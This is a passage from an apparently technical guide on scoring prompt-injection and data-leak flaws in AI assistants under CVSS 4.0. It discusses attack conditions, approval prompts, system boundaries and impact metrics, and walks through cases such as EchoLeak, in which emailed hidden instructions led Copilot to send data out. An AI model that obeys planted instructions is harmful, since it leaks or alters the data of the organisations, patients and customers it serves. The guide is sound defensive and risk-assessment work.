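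The vendor should record this kind of unreliability in the base vector if it occurs wherever the product runs. MAT is for conditions specific to the office. For example, the assistant may search thousands of files and pass only a few to the model, so a planted document has no effect unless somebody asks a question that retrieves it. Or the attack may depend on something the assistant remembers from an earlier conversation. If the attacker can plant that memory with a first email, the attacker controls the condition, and MAT:P is hard to justify. If the office has permanently turned memory off, the attack can't work there and the score should be zero.

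Limited running time is a weaker reason to set MAT:P for an assistant than for a server. FIRST's guide sets MAT:P for software build systems that exist only while a build is running, because the attacker can't choose when to attack. But an attacker can plant a hidden instruction before the assistant runs. If the assistant reads mail only at midnight, an email sent at noon will still be there.

Judging by the figures for Opus 4.5, limiting the number of attempts should help. The office could cap the messages that the assistant accepts from an unknown sender, or block a sender after one suspicious message. CVSS has no good place for either control. FIRST says that defences specific to a target belong in the environmental metrics, which suggests MAC, but the definition of AC leaves out the number of attempts. The office could therefore reduce its exposure considerably without changing the score.

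The published success rates may also overstate what an outsider who can only send email can do. In *BrowseSafe++*, the search continued until a verifier confirmed success, while someone emailing the office might see no response. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* found that attacks were stronger when the attacker could see the model's reasoning, but no exploitability metric covers whether the assistant shows its reasoning to outsiders. But an attacker could buy the same product and practise on it. CVSS scoring assumes that the attacker has advanced knowledge of the target, so the office shouldn't lower the score because the attacker can't observe the assistant.

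### The shared penalty for complexity and requirements

The choice between MAC and MAT does not change the score because both belong to EQ2. The staff assistant scores 8.2 with MAC:H, MAT:P or both, just as the score in FIRST's worked series stayed at 7.7 after adding MAT:P to MAC:H.

This result is odd because FIRST separated the metrics to avoid it. CVSS 3.1 had only Attack Complexity, so according to FIRST's User Guide, evading a serious defence lowered the score by the same amount as repeating an attack until it won a race, though evading the defence is much harder. CVSS 4.0 records the two difficulties in separate metrics, but either one still lowers the assistant's score by the same amount.

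CVSS 4.0 pools Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements when calculating a score. This helps with injection findings, because two scorers who disagree about which metric should reflect a one-in-ten success rate will publish different vectors but the same score, provided both record it under one of them. Pooling works less well for layered defences. Suppose an office filters its email and also restricts which documents the model retrieves. An attacker then has to evade the filter and get the planted document selected, but the second control doesn't lower the score any further. The office should still record both values so that readers of the vector string can see both obstacles.

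### Whether ordinary use counts as user interaction

Suppose the office changes the assistant so that it now reads an email only when an employee asks for a summary. The employee does nothing unusual, but the attack can't start without the request.

In March 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a draft manual for scoring AI vulnerabilities. The manual sets User Interaction to None when normal use of the product triggers the attack. Under that rule, the office's change has no effect, and the score stays at 8.7. Others treat opening or summarising a document as Passive, which gives a score of 7.1.

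FIRST's text favours Passive. FIRST uses that value for limited, involuntary interaction by a user who isn't trying to defeat any protection, such as visiting a website that an attacker has altered to show malicious content. Visiting a website is normal use, and if normal use were rated None, few cases of Passive would remain. FIRST also says in its guide that analysts typically rate document-based attacks involving users as Passive.

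A scorer who wants AI findings to be comparable with other findings should rate User Interaction as Passive when the attack depends on a user requesting a summary, and keep None for assistants that act unprompted. The manual's rule makes some sense as a judgment of severity, because staff who rely on an assistant will request summaries every day and the attacker won't wait long. But the same is true of a malicious script on a popular web page, which FIRST still rates Passive.

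Some cases fall between None and Passive. An employee may ask about travel expenses and cause the assistant to retrieve a poisoned document that the employee has never seen. Passive seems right here, because FIRST's wording, which CERT/CC's *User Interaction* repeats, includes participation by a "user-initiated process". None is more sensible when the assistant runs without a fresh request, such as when it produces a summary that an employee scheduled to run every morning. A person started that process too, perhaps months ago, but calling it Passive would leave almost nothing under None, since somebody switched on every assistant.

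*Anatomy of a CVSS v4.0 Vector String* counts receiving an email as Passive user interaction. This overstates the recipient's role when an assistant opens mail unprompted, because the injection can work without the recipient doing anything.

The two scores, 8.7 and 7.1, differ by 1.6 points, but both are rated High. If the office has also justified MAC:H, the manual's rule gives 8.2, which is High, and FIRST's reading gives 6.0, which is Medium. Anyone publishing an injection score should state which reading they used.

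### Approval prompts that users click through

An office can require employees to approve certain actions before the assistant carries them out. FIRST lists accepting a prompt or security warning as an example of Active interaction, so this requirement would lower the staff assistant's score from 8.7 to 6.9. But an employee who approves fifty harmless actions a day may approve the next one without reading it.

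A prompt that users habitually accept qualifies for MUI:A, as long as the attack fails without the click. A reflexive click arguably doesn't meet the part of FIRST's definition that requires "specific, conscious interactions". But the definition also covers interactions that actively subvert a protection mechanism, and that part doesn't mention what the user was thinking. FIRST also includes warnings in office software, which people have long clicked through.

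Many approval prompts don't meet that condition. If the assistant needs approval to send email but can pass information to an outsider another way, the attack doesn't need approval, and the prompt doesn't affect the score. An "always allow" button removes the interaction after its first use. A prompt that offers only a choice to continue, without showing what will be sent and to whom, technically still requires a click, but the employee can't tell an attack from an ordinary request.

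Document sandboxing is weak grounds for scoring a prompt injection as Active, although FIRST also accepts it for that value. FIRST reasons that the organisation opens attachments in isolation to check that they are safe, so an attacker must persuade somebody to fetch the file from a filtered store. Such a sandbox checks for malicious code, but a hidden instruction is only text, so the sandbox may well pass the document on to the mailbox, where the assistant reads it as before.

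Choosing Active instead of Passive lowers the score by only 0.2 points, but that is enough to turn a High finding into a Medium one. If the office repairs High findings within a month and Medium ones within a quarter, rating a click that staff make without thinking as Active could add two months to the deadline. The office could test the confirmation prompt by sending staff harmless but plainly suspicious actions and counting how many they refuse. MUI:A would be correct whatever the refusal rate, so the office should record the rate beside the vector and use it when setting the deadline.

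## Scoring what a manipulated assistant can reach

An attacker whose hidden instruction gets past the office's filter can do only what the assistant can do. To score the damage, the scorer first has to decide where the vulnerable system ends and any subsequent system begins. For an assistant connected to other software, that decision alone can change the score by a full point.

### Where the vulnerable system ends

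FIRST draws the boundary around a "system of interest", meaning computing logic with a coherent function and set of security policies. A product is a separate system if it serves its own purpose from the customer's point of view, but one that exists only to serve another system, such as a smart speaker's database, counts as part of that system.

Applied to the staff assistant, the test gives these results.

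| Part | Who else uses it | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Application (chat window, code that assembles the model's input) | Nobody | Vulnerable system |
| Model | Possibly many other products | Vulnerable system, because the customer buys it as part of the assistant |
| Retrieval store (searchable index of documents) | Nobody | Vulnerable system |
| Mailbox | Staff, with or without the assistant | Subsequent system |
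| Connectors (code that calls other software) | Nobody | Vulnerable system |
| Software behind the connectors, such as a calendar | Staff | Subsequent system |

The correct entry for the mailbox row depends on how the assistant accesses email, even if the attacker gets the same emails either way. Some assistants copy every email into their own index, so a leak from the index is a loss inside the vulnerable system. Others fetch email from the mailbox when they need it, so the loss is outside that system.

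FIRST's User Guide also supports a different reading. In one of its eleven boundary cases, an application gives users restricted access to resources it shares with other software, and an attacker exploits a flaw to reach resources that should be off limits. FIRST finds no subsequent system impact because a valid path across the trust boundary already existed. The office created such a path when it connected the assistant to its mailboxes. Another case treats a web application and its database as one system if they share credentials. A scorer who considers the mailbox's purpose would therefore treat it as a separate system, while one who considers how the assistant reaches it would treat it as part of the vulnerable system.

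Conventional software has the same problem. XWiki, an open-source wiki, lets some users run code on the host server. A contributor to the forum thread *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories* says that an attack reaching the host arguably crosses no boundary, since those users are already allowed to run code there. But other users lack that right, so the boundary might still exist for them.

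The leak scores 8.7 (VC:H) if the mailbox is treated as part of the vulnerable system, and 7.7 (VC:N, SC:H) if it is treated as a subsequent system. The second vector has no High impact on the vulnerable system, so it falls in MacroVector 002101, which has a top score of 7.9. The calculation then subtracts 0.2 because the leak doesn't affect the subsequent system's integrity or availability. Both scores are rated High, but if an employee must first ask for a summary, they fall to 7.1 and 6.3, which lowers the second rating to Medium.

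The path reading seems better for AI assistants because the office knows what it has connected but may not know whether the vendor's product copies mail or fetches it. Scoring the loss as both VC:H and SC:H would give 9.2 (Critical), but it would count the same emails twice. The advisory should state which boundary the scorer chose, because a reader can't tell from VC:H alone whether it includes the mailbox.

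### Impact metrics as a record of permissions

A customer can replace all six impact values, and for an assistant the replacements amount to a list of what it may do.

| Metric | Reason to raise it | Reason to lower it |
|---|---|---|
| MVC | The index holds restricted documents | The index holds only public or routine documents |
| MVI | The assistant can edit the records it manages | Its access is read-only |
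| MVA | A manipulated assistant can exhaust its own service | Spare capacity keeps the service running |
| MSC | It can read payroll or other connected software | The connection covers one harmless folder |
| MSI | It can write to connected software | The connection has no write functions |
| MSA | It can shut down servers | It has no administrative functions |

FIRST's documents support some of these changes. Under the Consumer Implementation Guide, an analyst can lower MVI to Low or None for a container whose contents nobody can alter. The specification gives the example of a service that runs with administrator privileges by default. A customer who runs it with fewer privileges can lower all three vulnerable system impacts to Low. But the guide has no example for MSC, MSI or MSA, the metrics that matter most for an assistant with many connections.

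The guide also says that controls on impact protect the system itself, "not the data that is present on the system". This conflicts with the guide's own use of encryption to lower MVC, and with the specification, which defines confidentiality by the information a system manages. An assistant has little besides data worth protecting, so a scorer should follow the specification.

A restriction justifies a lower value only if it applies to the connection the attacker would use. A read-only container stops an attacker from altering the assistant's program files, but an assistant inside it can still edit a calendar if it has permission. Sandboxing the code that the assistant runs doesn't restrict the assistant's ordinary requests to the mail server. Removing the edit function from the calendar connection does justify a lower value, and it is easier to validate than a filter because the office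 doesn't have to estimate how often the model would resist an instruction to edit.

Permission to delete files is scored under integrity. In FIRST's example, an attacker deletes all the web files in a directory, but there is no loss of availability because the web service still runs. An assistant that can erase the office's shared drive therefore justifies MVI:H if the drive is part of the vulnerable system, or MSI:H if it belongs to a subsequent system. It does not justify a higher availability impact while the drive keeps working.

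FIRST also counts it as an integrity loss when a user can deny having performed a critical action. Suppose the assistant sends email in employees' names, and the logs don't show whether the employee or the assistant wrote a message. An attacker could then inject an instruction that makes the assistant approve an invoice, and nobody could establish who had approved it. The office has grounds to score an integrity impact even if the attacker altered no stored record.

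The score also depends on the attacker's own permissions, because FIRST counts only an increase in access. An employee who tricks the assistant into revealing emails they could already open gains no new access, so the finding scores 0.0. If the assistant instead uses a single account that can read every mailbox, the same trick exposes the whole company's mail. The finding is then rated VC:H, and it scores 7.1 because the attacker needs a login. An outsider starts with no access, so everything they obtain counts.

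Many assistants run with the permissions of the user making the request, so a hidden instruction can reach far more when the finance director triggers it than when a trainee does. A single vector for the whole office has to assume the finance director's level of access.

### The public assistant and false answers

MVC:N gives the website assistant a score of 0.0, even though a hidden instruction in a visitor's comment could make the assistant give other visitors the wrong phone number or refund policy. FIRST says that a system's base score must not be 0.0 if a user or operator has to take action. By the same logic, an environmental score of 0.0 means the owner doesn't need to act.

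Whether the false answer is a loss of integrity depends on which part of FIRST's definition the scorer uses. Integrity refers to "the trustworthiness and veracity of information", so a false answer would count as a loss. Under the next sentence of the definition, an attacker harms a system's integrity by modifying its data without authorisation, which would exclude this case because the website's pages are unchanged.

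The closest conventional case is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page and it runs in other visitors' browsers. FIRST counts the effect on those browsers as an impact on subsequent systems, even though the flaw is in the web application. A planted comment that changes what other visitors read is similar enough to count too. An answer that an attacker extracts for their own use is different because it gives nobody else false information.

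For the website assistant, a Low integrity impact scores 6.9, whether the loss is in the vulnerable system or a subsequent system. A High impact in the vulnerable system scores 8.7. Under the specification, High applies only to total loss of integrity or to changes with a direct, serious consequence, which would fit an assistant that tells customers which bank account to pay. Wrong opening hours would rate Low. The owner can keep the score of 0.0 only if strangers' text cannot affect the answers other people get, for example because the assistant no longer reads comments.

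The staff assistant's score hardly depends on this question. Adding VI:L to its VC:H raises the score from 8.7 to 8.8.

### The hospital's medication orders

If the hospital treats the ordering system as part of the vulnerable system, it replaces the vendor's VI:N with MVI:H. The confidentiality and integrity impacts are then both High, the MacroVector is 000200, and the score is 9.3 (Critical). The deduction for the lack of availability impact is too small to change the rounded score.

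The boundary matters more here than it did for the office.

| What the hospital places outside the vulnerable system | Documents leak | Documents leak and orders change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 (VC:H) | 9.3 (VC:H, MVI:H) |
| The ordering system | 8.7 (VC:H) | 9.2 (VC:H, MSI:H) |
| The ordering system and the documents | 7.7 (MVC:N, MSC:H) | 7.8 (MVC:N, MSC:H, MSI:H) |

In the last row, the ability to change prescriptions adds only 0.1 to the score. The leaked documents already put EQ4 at level 1, so the changed orders can move the vector only within its set. A hospital would get this result if it applied the smart speaker test strictly and treated everything doctors use without the assistant as outside the vulnerable system.

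These scores do not yet include physical injury, for which CVSS has a separate value, MSI:S. Even without it, 7.8 is hard to defend when a stranger's document can make the assistant rewrite a prescription. This is another reason to prefer the path reading, under which the ordering system counts as inside because the hospital chose to connect it.

### Reachable harm and achievable harm

The hospital included changes to medication orders in its impact score, although the researcher demonstrated only a leak. This is consistent with the Cloud Security Alliance's draft manual, which tells scorers to rate impact on everything the agent's tools can reach, even if nobody has shown an attack reaching it.

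FIRST's narrower instruction is to limit impact to a "reasonable, final outcome" that analysts are confident an attacker can achieve, so the web server's stolen password counts only as lost confidentiality. But if a user already logged in to an operating system obtains the administrator's password, that user can log out and back in as the administrator, so FIRST scores all three impacts as High, for a total of 8.5. Analysts can score an impact without seeing the attack happen, as long as they know a route exists.

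An injected assistant often resembles the logged-in user. If it reads an outsider's document and can call the ordering system in the same session without approval, an attacker has a route to that system, and the hospital is right to count it. The manual's rule also avoids rewarding vendors for short tests, as scoring only what the tester achieved would. A tester with one afternoon may stop at the first leaked file, while an attacker can keep going.

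An attacker can't always use a tool that the assistant can reach. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, adapted attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded about five times as often when they aimed to influence an answer as when they aimed to change something in an application. A connection may also accept only certain values, or a second system may check each order. Under the manual's rule, a scorer who looks only at the list of tools would miss these limits.

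A better rule would count every tool that the assistant can call after reading untrusted text, unless a control outside the model prevents the harmful use. This still requires a known route, as FIRST does, but not a demonstration of every harm. If the attacker has to exploit a second flaw, for example in the calendar software, FIRST's separate procedure for chains applies. The analyst lists both flaws with their own scores, then publishes a combined score that uses the easier exploitability values and the more serious impacts.

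The manual also uses the consumer's metric names for scores that a provider assigns. MSI:H affects the calculation just as SI:H does, but a customer who sees MSI:H would mistake the provider's assumption for a fact about a particular deployment. A vector string may also contain each metric only once, so if the hospital enters its own MSI, it replaces the provider's. Providers who like the manual's rule can apply it with the ordinary names, SC, SI and SA.

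No vendor has to follow the manual. The Alliance recently became a CVE Numbering Authority, which can assign identifiers in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. However, Security MEA's *CSAI Foundation Advances Efforts to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* quotes the Alliance as saying it will at first cover only flaws in its own software tools.

### When every impact is High

Three levels per metric are too few to distinguish between agents with broad access. The scores below assume an outside attacker who needs no help from a user, and every row except the last is scored as a single system.

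| What the agent can do | Impact values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Read one confidential folder | VC:H | 8.7 |
| Read all the company's mail and files | VC:H | 8.7 |
| Read everything and make minor calendar edits | VC:H, VI:L | 8.8 |
| Read everything and change payment records | VC:H, VI:H | 9.3 |
| Read everything, change payment records and delete every file | VC:H, VI:H | 9.3 |
| All of that, and shut down the company's servers | VC:H, VI:H, VA:H | 9.3 |
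| The same powers over separate systems too | All six High | 10.0 |

The first two agents could disclose very different amounts of information, but they have the same vector because disclosing one sufficiently damaging document warrants VC:H.

Customers who reduce an agent's access may not see a lower score. Suppose the agent can write to ten important systems and the company revokes nine of the permissions. MSI is still High because the agent can write to the tenth system. A successful attack would now do much less damage, but anyone who judges the work by CVSS will see no improvement until the company revokes the last permission.

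The manual's rule makes this worse, because it gives general-purpose agents the maximum on most impact metrics before the scorer examines the flaw. Injection findings for these agents would then differ only in how easy the attack is. A company with many such findings should list the connected systems and permissions beside each vector, and use that list to rank findings with the same score.

### EchoLeak

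Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their organisation's email and files, much like the office's document assistant. In 2025 the security team Aim Labs found that an outsider could use an email to extract information from Copilot, and reported several attack chains to Microsoft, according to SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability*. Aim Labs called the flaw EchoLeak, and its CVE identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

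The attacker sends an employee an email containing hidden instructions. According to a social media post collected in Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*, the email can sit unopened until the employee asks Copilot a routine question and the retrieval step adds the email to the model's input. Copilot then follows the instructions and sends sensitive data out. PT Security's *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) says that the attack relied on automatic tool calls and on bypassing the content security policy, a browser rule that restricts which addresses a page may contact. It gives poor isolation between trust boundaries inside Copilot as the cause.

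The official description lists only "information" as what an attacker could disclose, without specifying which emails or files. In mid-June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation (GCVE vulnerability database, 2025), so no customer's data is known to have leaked.

Microsoft and NVD gave EchoLeak different scores under CVSS 3.1. That version uses a single set of impact values for both the vulnerable component and subsequent systems. Its Scope metric records whether the harm extends beyond the authority that governs the vulnerable component.

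| | Scope | Confidentiality | Integrity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Changed | High | Low | 9.3 (Critical) |
| NVD | Unchanged | High | None | 7.5 (High) |

Microsoft's values appear in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), and Intruder lists NVD's. They differ only on scope and integrity, the two metrics disputed above for the document assistant, and these differences account for the whole 1.8-point gap. Changing only scope would raise NVD's score from 7.5 to 8.6, and changing only integrity would raise it to 8.2. The records include no reason for Microsoft's Low value for integrity. Perhaps Microsoft counted Copilot's manipulated behaviour as a loss of integrity.

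CISA also changed its own assessment, which rates technical impact as partial or total. A total rating means full control of the software or disclosure of all the information on the vulnerable system. The record history in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows "partial" on 11 June 2025, and the decision that GCVE dates to 14 June shows "total".

Two months later, Microsoft disclosed another information leak in Copilot's business chat, CVE-2025-53787. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53787* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores it 8.2. STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025) lists scope as unchanged, but it gives integrity as None in the vector, with a score of 7.5, and as Low in the list of metrics. Low fits both the 8.2 and STAR Labs' temporal score of 7.1. If Low is correct, the values match Microsoft's for EchoLeak except for scope, and that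 difference alone separates a High finding from a Critical one. The second flaw may have stayed within one boundary, but the public descriptions are too short to check this.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists EchoLeak's CVSS 4.0 severity as pending analysis. Translating the CVSS 3.1 scores from NVD and Microsoft into version 4.0 reverses their order. NVD's reading becomes VC:H, which scores 8.7. If Microsoft meant that the losses were outside Copilot, its reading becomes SC:H and SI:L, which scores 7.8. Placing the harm outside Copilot raised the score in CVSS 3.1 but lowers it in 4.0. Microsoft's reading would score higher than NVD's only if it also recorded a High loss of confidentiality inside Copilot, which would give 9.2.

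Suppose Microsoft had published a CVSS 4.0 vector with VC:H and no other impact, and two customers re-scored it. One is a law firm whose lawyers let Copilot read client correspondence, so it has no reason to change VC:H and its score stays at 8.7. The other is a training company that has given Copilot only to a trial team, whose accounts hold course bookings and published teaching material. It sets MVC:L and gets 6.9. If both customers assumed that the attack works only after an employee asks Copilot a question, the scores would be 7.1 and 5.3.

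Neither customer could have installed a fix, because only Microsoft runs Copilot. PT Security dates the fix to May 2025, before the CVE record became public on 11 June. The scores could still have helped each customer decide how urgently to search its logs for an earlier leak, which was much more urgent for the law firm.

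## Security requirements and data leakage

The training company lowered its EchoLeak score by recording a smaller confidentiality loss (MVC:L). A customer can instead leave the loss unchanged and rate how much it would matter, using the three security requirements: CR for confidentiality, IR for integrity and AR for availability.

FIRST defines the levels of each security requirement by the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would probably do to the organisation or to "individuals associated with the organization", such as employees and customers. High means a catastrophic effect, Medium a serious one and Low a limited one.

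Those words leave a lot to judgment, so FIRST's User Guide gives examples.

| | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR | Data at the highest classification, or unencrypted login credentials | Other non-public data | Data that anyone may see |
| IR | Financial transactions, personal data or data used for health decisions | Data used for business decisions (at least Medium) | No example |
| AR | Must recover within 24 hours | Must recover within one to five days | Can wait longer, or has full spare capacity |

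The hospital's document assistant needs IR:H because doctors rely on the medication orders. The website's assistant can have CR:L. The office has to set CR to match the most sensitive document its assistant can read.

FIRST bases CR on the data a system stores or uses, and excludes data that only passes through unprocessed, as in a network switch. An assistant uses every document it gives to the model, so those documents count towards its CR even if it keeps no copy. An organisation that fills in the requirements automatically can easily get this wrong. The inventory that FIRST recommends can list CR, IR and AR for each server, and FIRST's Consumer Implementation Guide says that central banks require banks to keep such ratings. The server that runs the assistant may hold only program code and have a Low CR, even though the assistant reads the board's email.

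FIRST lets an analyst lower the Confidentiality Requirement (CR) by one level if the data is encrypted on disk, but the office shouldn't claim this reduction because the assistant reads the documents decrypted.

### High, and everything below it

Setting CR to Medium lowers the staff assistant's score from 8.7 to 7.9, exactly as setting it to Low does.

CR:M and CR:L give the same score because the lookup table only distinguishes High from everything else. With a High confidentiality impact, CR:H puts EQ6 at level 0, and either lower value puts it at level 1. Medium and Low then differ by a single step within the same MacroVector, giving scores of 7.93 and 7.90, which both round to 7.9.

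The choice between a Medium and a Low requirement can change the severity rating when a score is near a boundary. A flaw with High impact on all three properties of the vulnerable system scores 9.3 by default, 9.0 (Critical) with all three requirements at Medium, and 8.9 (High) with all three at Low. For an ordinary leak, though, an office that has ruled out a High requirement needn't spend long choosing between Medium and Low.

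The requirements also interact. EQ6 stays at level 0 as long as one High impact has a matching High requirement. If the hospital treats the ordering system as part of the vulnerable system, its score is 9.3, and setting CR to Low would not change that, because IR:H already matches the High integrity impact. Requirements that have no bearing on the flaw can still change the score. Setting both IR and AR to Low reduces the staff assistant's score from 8.7 to 8.6, even though the leak affects neither integrity nor availability, because the calculation counts the steps in all three requirements.

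### No effect on connected systems

In FIRST's tables, CR applies to VC, IR to VI and AR to VA. No security requirement applies to SC, SI or SA, so CR does not affect the score if the scorer places the leaked mailboxes outside the vulnerable system.

| How the scorer records the leak | CR:H | CR:M | CR:L |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC:H | 8.7 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| VC:L | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| SC:H, no impact on the vulnerable system | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
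| VC:H, and an employee must ask for a summary | 7.1 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| SC:H, and an employee must ask for a summary | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The second row shows that the requirements also have no effect unless at least one impact on the vulnerable system is High. Without a High impact, EQ6 is at level 1 whatever the requirements are. EQ3 and EQ6 are then at their lowest possible pair of levels, and Debian's *cvss4.py* leaves the pair out of the reduction.

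As the last two rows show, treating the mailboxes as part of the vulnerable system gives the higher score with CR:H but the lower score with CR:M.

This gap in the requirements is minor for a web server, because most of what an attacker wants is on the server. It is serious for an AI agent, whose own software may hold little of value while the systems it can operate hold the payroll and customer accounts. The company may have rated each of those systems carefully in its inventory, but the vector includes only one Confidentiality Requirement (CR), which describes the agent. CVSS 3.1 did not have this problem because it had one set of impacts and applied the requirements to them regardless of which system was affected.

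A scorer can partly work around the problem by changing MSC. If the connected mailbox contains only room bookings, changing MSC from High to Low lowers the score from 7.7 to 6.9. However, FIRST's definition of High includes any total loss of confidentiality, so a strict scorer has to keep MSC:H if the attacker can read every booking in the mailbox. The other workaround is to treat whatever the agent can reach as part of the vulnerable system, which brings CR back into the calculation.

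### Four kinds of leak

Confidentiality Requirement (CR) describes the system, while Vulnerable System Confidentiality (VC) describes what the flaw exposes. If an assistant holds payroll data, its CR is High even for a finding that reveals only its system prompt. If the prompt is harmless, the scorer accounts for that in VC and leaves CR at High.

The table below uses the vendor's values for how the attack works and assumes that the leaked data is inside the vulnerable system.

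| What leaks | Values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt that the vendor already publishes | MVC:N | 0.0 |
| System prompt with a few supplier discounts | MVC:L, any CR | 6.9 |
| System prompt with a working administrator password | MVC:H, CR:H | 8.7 |
| All the company's files, none of them highly sensitive | MVC:H, CR:M | 7.9 |
| Company files that include plans for a takeover | MVC:H, CR:H | 8.7 |
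| Another customer's medical or financial records | MVC:H, CR:H | 8.7 |
| Scraps of memorised training data | MVC:L, any CR | 6.9 |
| Patient notes that the attacker can request by name | MVC:H, CR:H | 8.7 |

The password row follows from FIRST's rule that a system storing unencrypted credentials needs CR:H. The rule covers credentials written into scripts and source code. FIRST doesn't mention system prompts, but developers use them for much the same purpose.

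For retrieved company files, VC measures how much confidentiality is lost, and CR measures how much that loss would harm the company. If an attacker can extract every file, VC is High even when the files are routine. CR:M then indicates that disclosing them would be serious but not catastrophic. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) describes a flaw of this kind that could have let an attacker steal Copilot data after a single click. If the click counts as Active interaction and the data as part of Copilot, the flaw scores 6.9 for a company with highly sensitive files and 5.5 for one with routine files.

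When a service leaks one customer's records to another, the Confidentiality Requirement depends on who is scoring. The company running the service must consider all its customers, because FIRST's definition covers them. Each customer considers only its own records, because those are all it has on the service.

Memorised training data is the hardest to rate. An attacker who extracts fragments from a model usually can't choose which ones, and FIRST gives that lack of control as a reason to rate the confidentiality impact Low. CR then has no effect, but it does matter if a hospital has fine-tuned a model on its own clinical notes and an attacker can request a particular patient's information. The hospital's inventory could easily miss this because the server holds a model file and no patient database.

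### Whether impact concerns the system or its data

The Consumer Implementation Guide ties impact to the system, while the specification ties it to the system's information. This conflict matters most for leaks. The two approaches give similar results for most products, but a leak from an AI assistant often exposes data without affecting the software.

If a scorer applied the guide's sentence literally to the staff assistant, every impact would be None and the score would be 0.0. The attacker has the office's email, but the assistant still runs, and its settings and passwords are intact. EchoLeak would also have scored 0.0 for every customer, which can't be what FIRST intended.

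A milder reading fits the rest of the guide better. FIRST says that the modified base metrics record controls and the requirements record the asset's importance. Its list of inventory data links encryption settings to MVC and the confidentiality of data to CR. On this reading, the sensitivity of the documents affects only CR, and an analyst can't set MVC:N for the public website because it has no control that stops the leak. The analyst can only set CR:L, so a leak of public web pages would score 7.9, the same as a leak of every routine document in the office.

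The guide's example has the same weakness. It describes a screen that shows a cafeteria menu, and suggests that all three security requirements may be Low because little harm would follow if the menu leaked, changed or disappeared. For a flaw that gives an attacker complete control of the screen, those settings lower the score only from 9.3 to 8.9, which is still rated High.

Under the specification, confidentiality means limiting information to authorised users. Everyone is authorised to read a public page, so disclosing it causes no confidentiality loss, and the website's operator can set MVC:N and score the leak 0.0. This is consistent with FIRST's User Guide, in which the confidentiality and integrity metrics refer to effects on the data a service uses. Scorers should therefore use CR only to rate the importance of restricted information.

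### Asana's cross-customer exposure

A 2025 leak at Asana, which makes project management software, shows how much these choices matter. On 1 May, Asana launched a server using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI applications to other software. The server let customers ask an AI application questions about their Asana projects. Asana found a flaw in the server on 4 June and took it offline from 5 to 17 June, as Lyons reported in The Register.

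The flaw could have exposed one organisation's data to MCP users in another. The security company UpGuard (2025) reports that no outside attack caused the incident and that the exposure was limited to what the MCP user's permissions covered. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) lists task details, project and team information, comments and uploaded files among the data at risk, and reports that about 1,000 customers were affected.

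Asana's public account didn't explain the coding error, so any vector involves some guesswork. The recipient needed access to the MCP server, which suggests PR:L. If the flaw was also reachable over the internet, with no defence to evade and no help needed from the victim, two hypothetical customers could then score it. One advises companies on takeovers, so a task name could reveal a deal. The other is a theatre company that uses Asana to plan rehearsals and order paint.

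| How the scorer records the leak | Takeover adviser, CR:H | Theatre company, CR:L |
|---|---|---|
| VC:H | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| VC:L | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| SC:H | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The two customers' scores differ only in the first row. A scorer could defend VC:L by arguing that the recipient did not choose what to see, but even a single uploaded file might be very damaging to the adviser. The case for SC:H is that Asana's project database also serves people who never use the MCP server, so it has a purpose of its own. That argument follows FIRST's boundary test, but it gives a leak of a theatre's paint orders the same score as a leak about a secret takeover.

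The first row is the best of the three because the MCP server existed to give access to that data. It still leaves out how long the exposure lasted. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* describes a month of leaks, but a flaw open for an hour would have the same vector.

### What a single CR value leaves out

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found an exposed storage area belonging to the AI service 302.ai. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) puts the total at 17.6 million files. Over 144,000 of them were records of AI conversations containing personal details. The exposed files also included business documents, according to Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026). Cybernews did not confirm any malicious access.

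If anyone on the internet could read the files without logging in, the leak has the same base vector as the document assistant's leak and scores 8.7. Suppose a clinic used the service to answer patients' questions and an advertising agency used it to draft slogans. The clinic would set CR:H, which leaves the score at 8.7. The agency would set CR:L and get 7.9, or MVC:N and get 0.0 if it had since published everything it sent to the service.

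Each of those customers has fairly uniform data, but 302.ai itself held private conversations and business files together, so a single CR has to cover both. Setting the CR by the most sensitive item is the safe choice, but it also raises the score of a flaw that exposes only routine files. An organisation that wants a lower CR for its routine documents can give them a separate assistant and index. This would also limit what an attacker could steal through an injected instruction, so the lower score would reflect a real improvement in security.

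Classifying each document separately can also understate the risk when an assistant can combine them. A calendar entry, a hotel booking and a list of visitors may each be routine, but together they can reveal which company the directors plan to buy. An attacker can simply ask the assistant to summarise the material. If the office followed the classification of each file, it would choose CR:M and get a score of 7.9. FIRST defines CR by the effect of losing confidentiality, which supports CR:H and a score of 8.7. The definition is the better guide here, so the office should rate the most damaging answer the assistant could give.

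The number of people affected has little effect on the score. FIRST allows the volume of data to influence CR but says that the type should matter more, and the number of affected customers is outside the scope of CVSS. One clinic patient's chat log and 144,000 such logs can therefore both score 8.7. This is partly reasonable, because a leak can ruin one person's life, and a score based on the number of victims would make such a leak look trivial. But an organisation that has to notify the victims needs the number and should record it separately.

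FIRST's definition covers individuals "associated with" the organisation, so it may exclude outsiders. Employees and customers clearly qualify, but a patient's chat log might also describe a violent former partner, and a model might have memorised the address of somebody who has never heard of the company using it. A scorer could read "associated" broadly enough to include them. A company that reads the word narrowly could set CR:L for a model that contains many strangers' personal details, arguing that their disclosure would do the company little harm.

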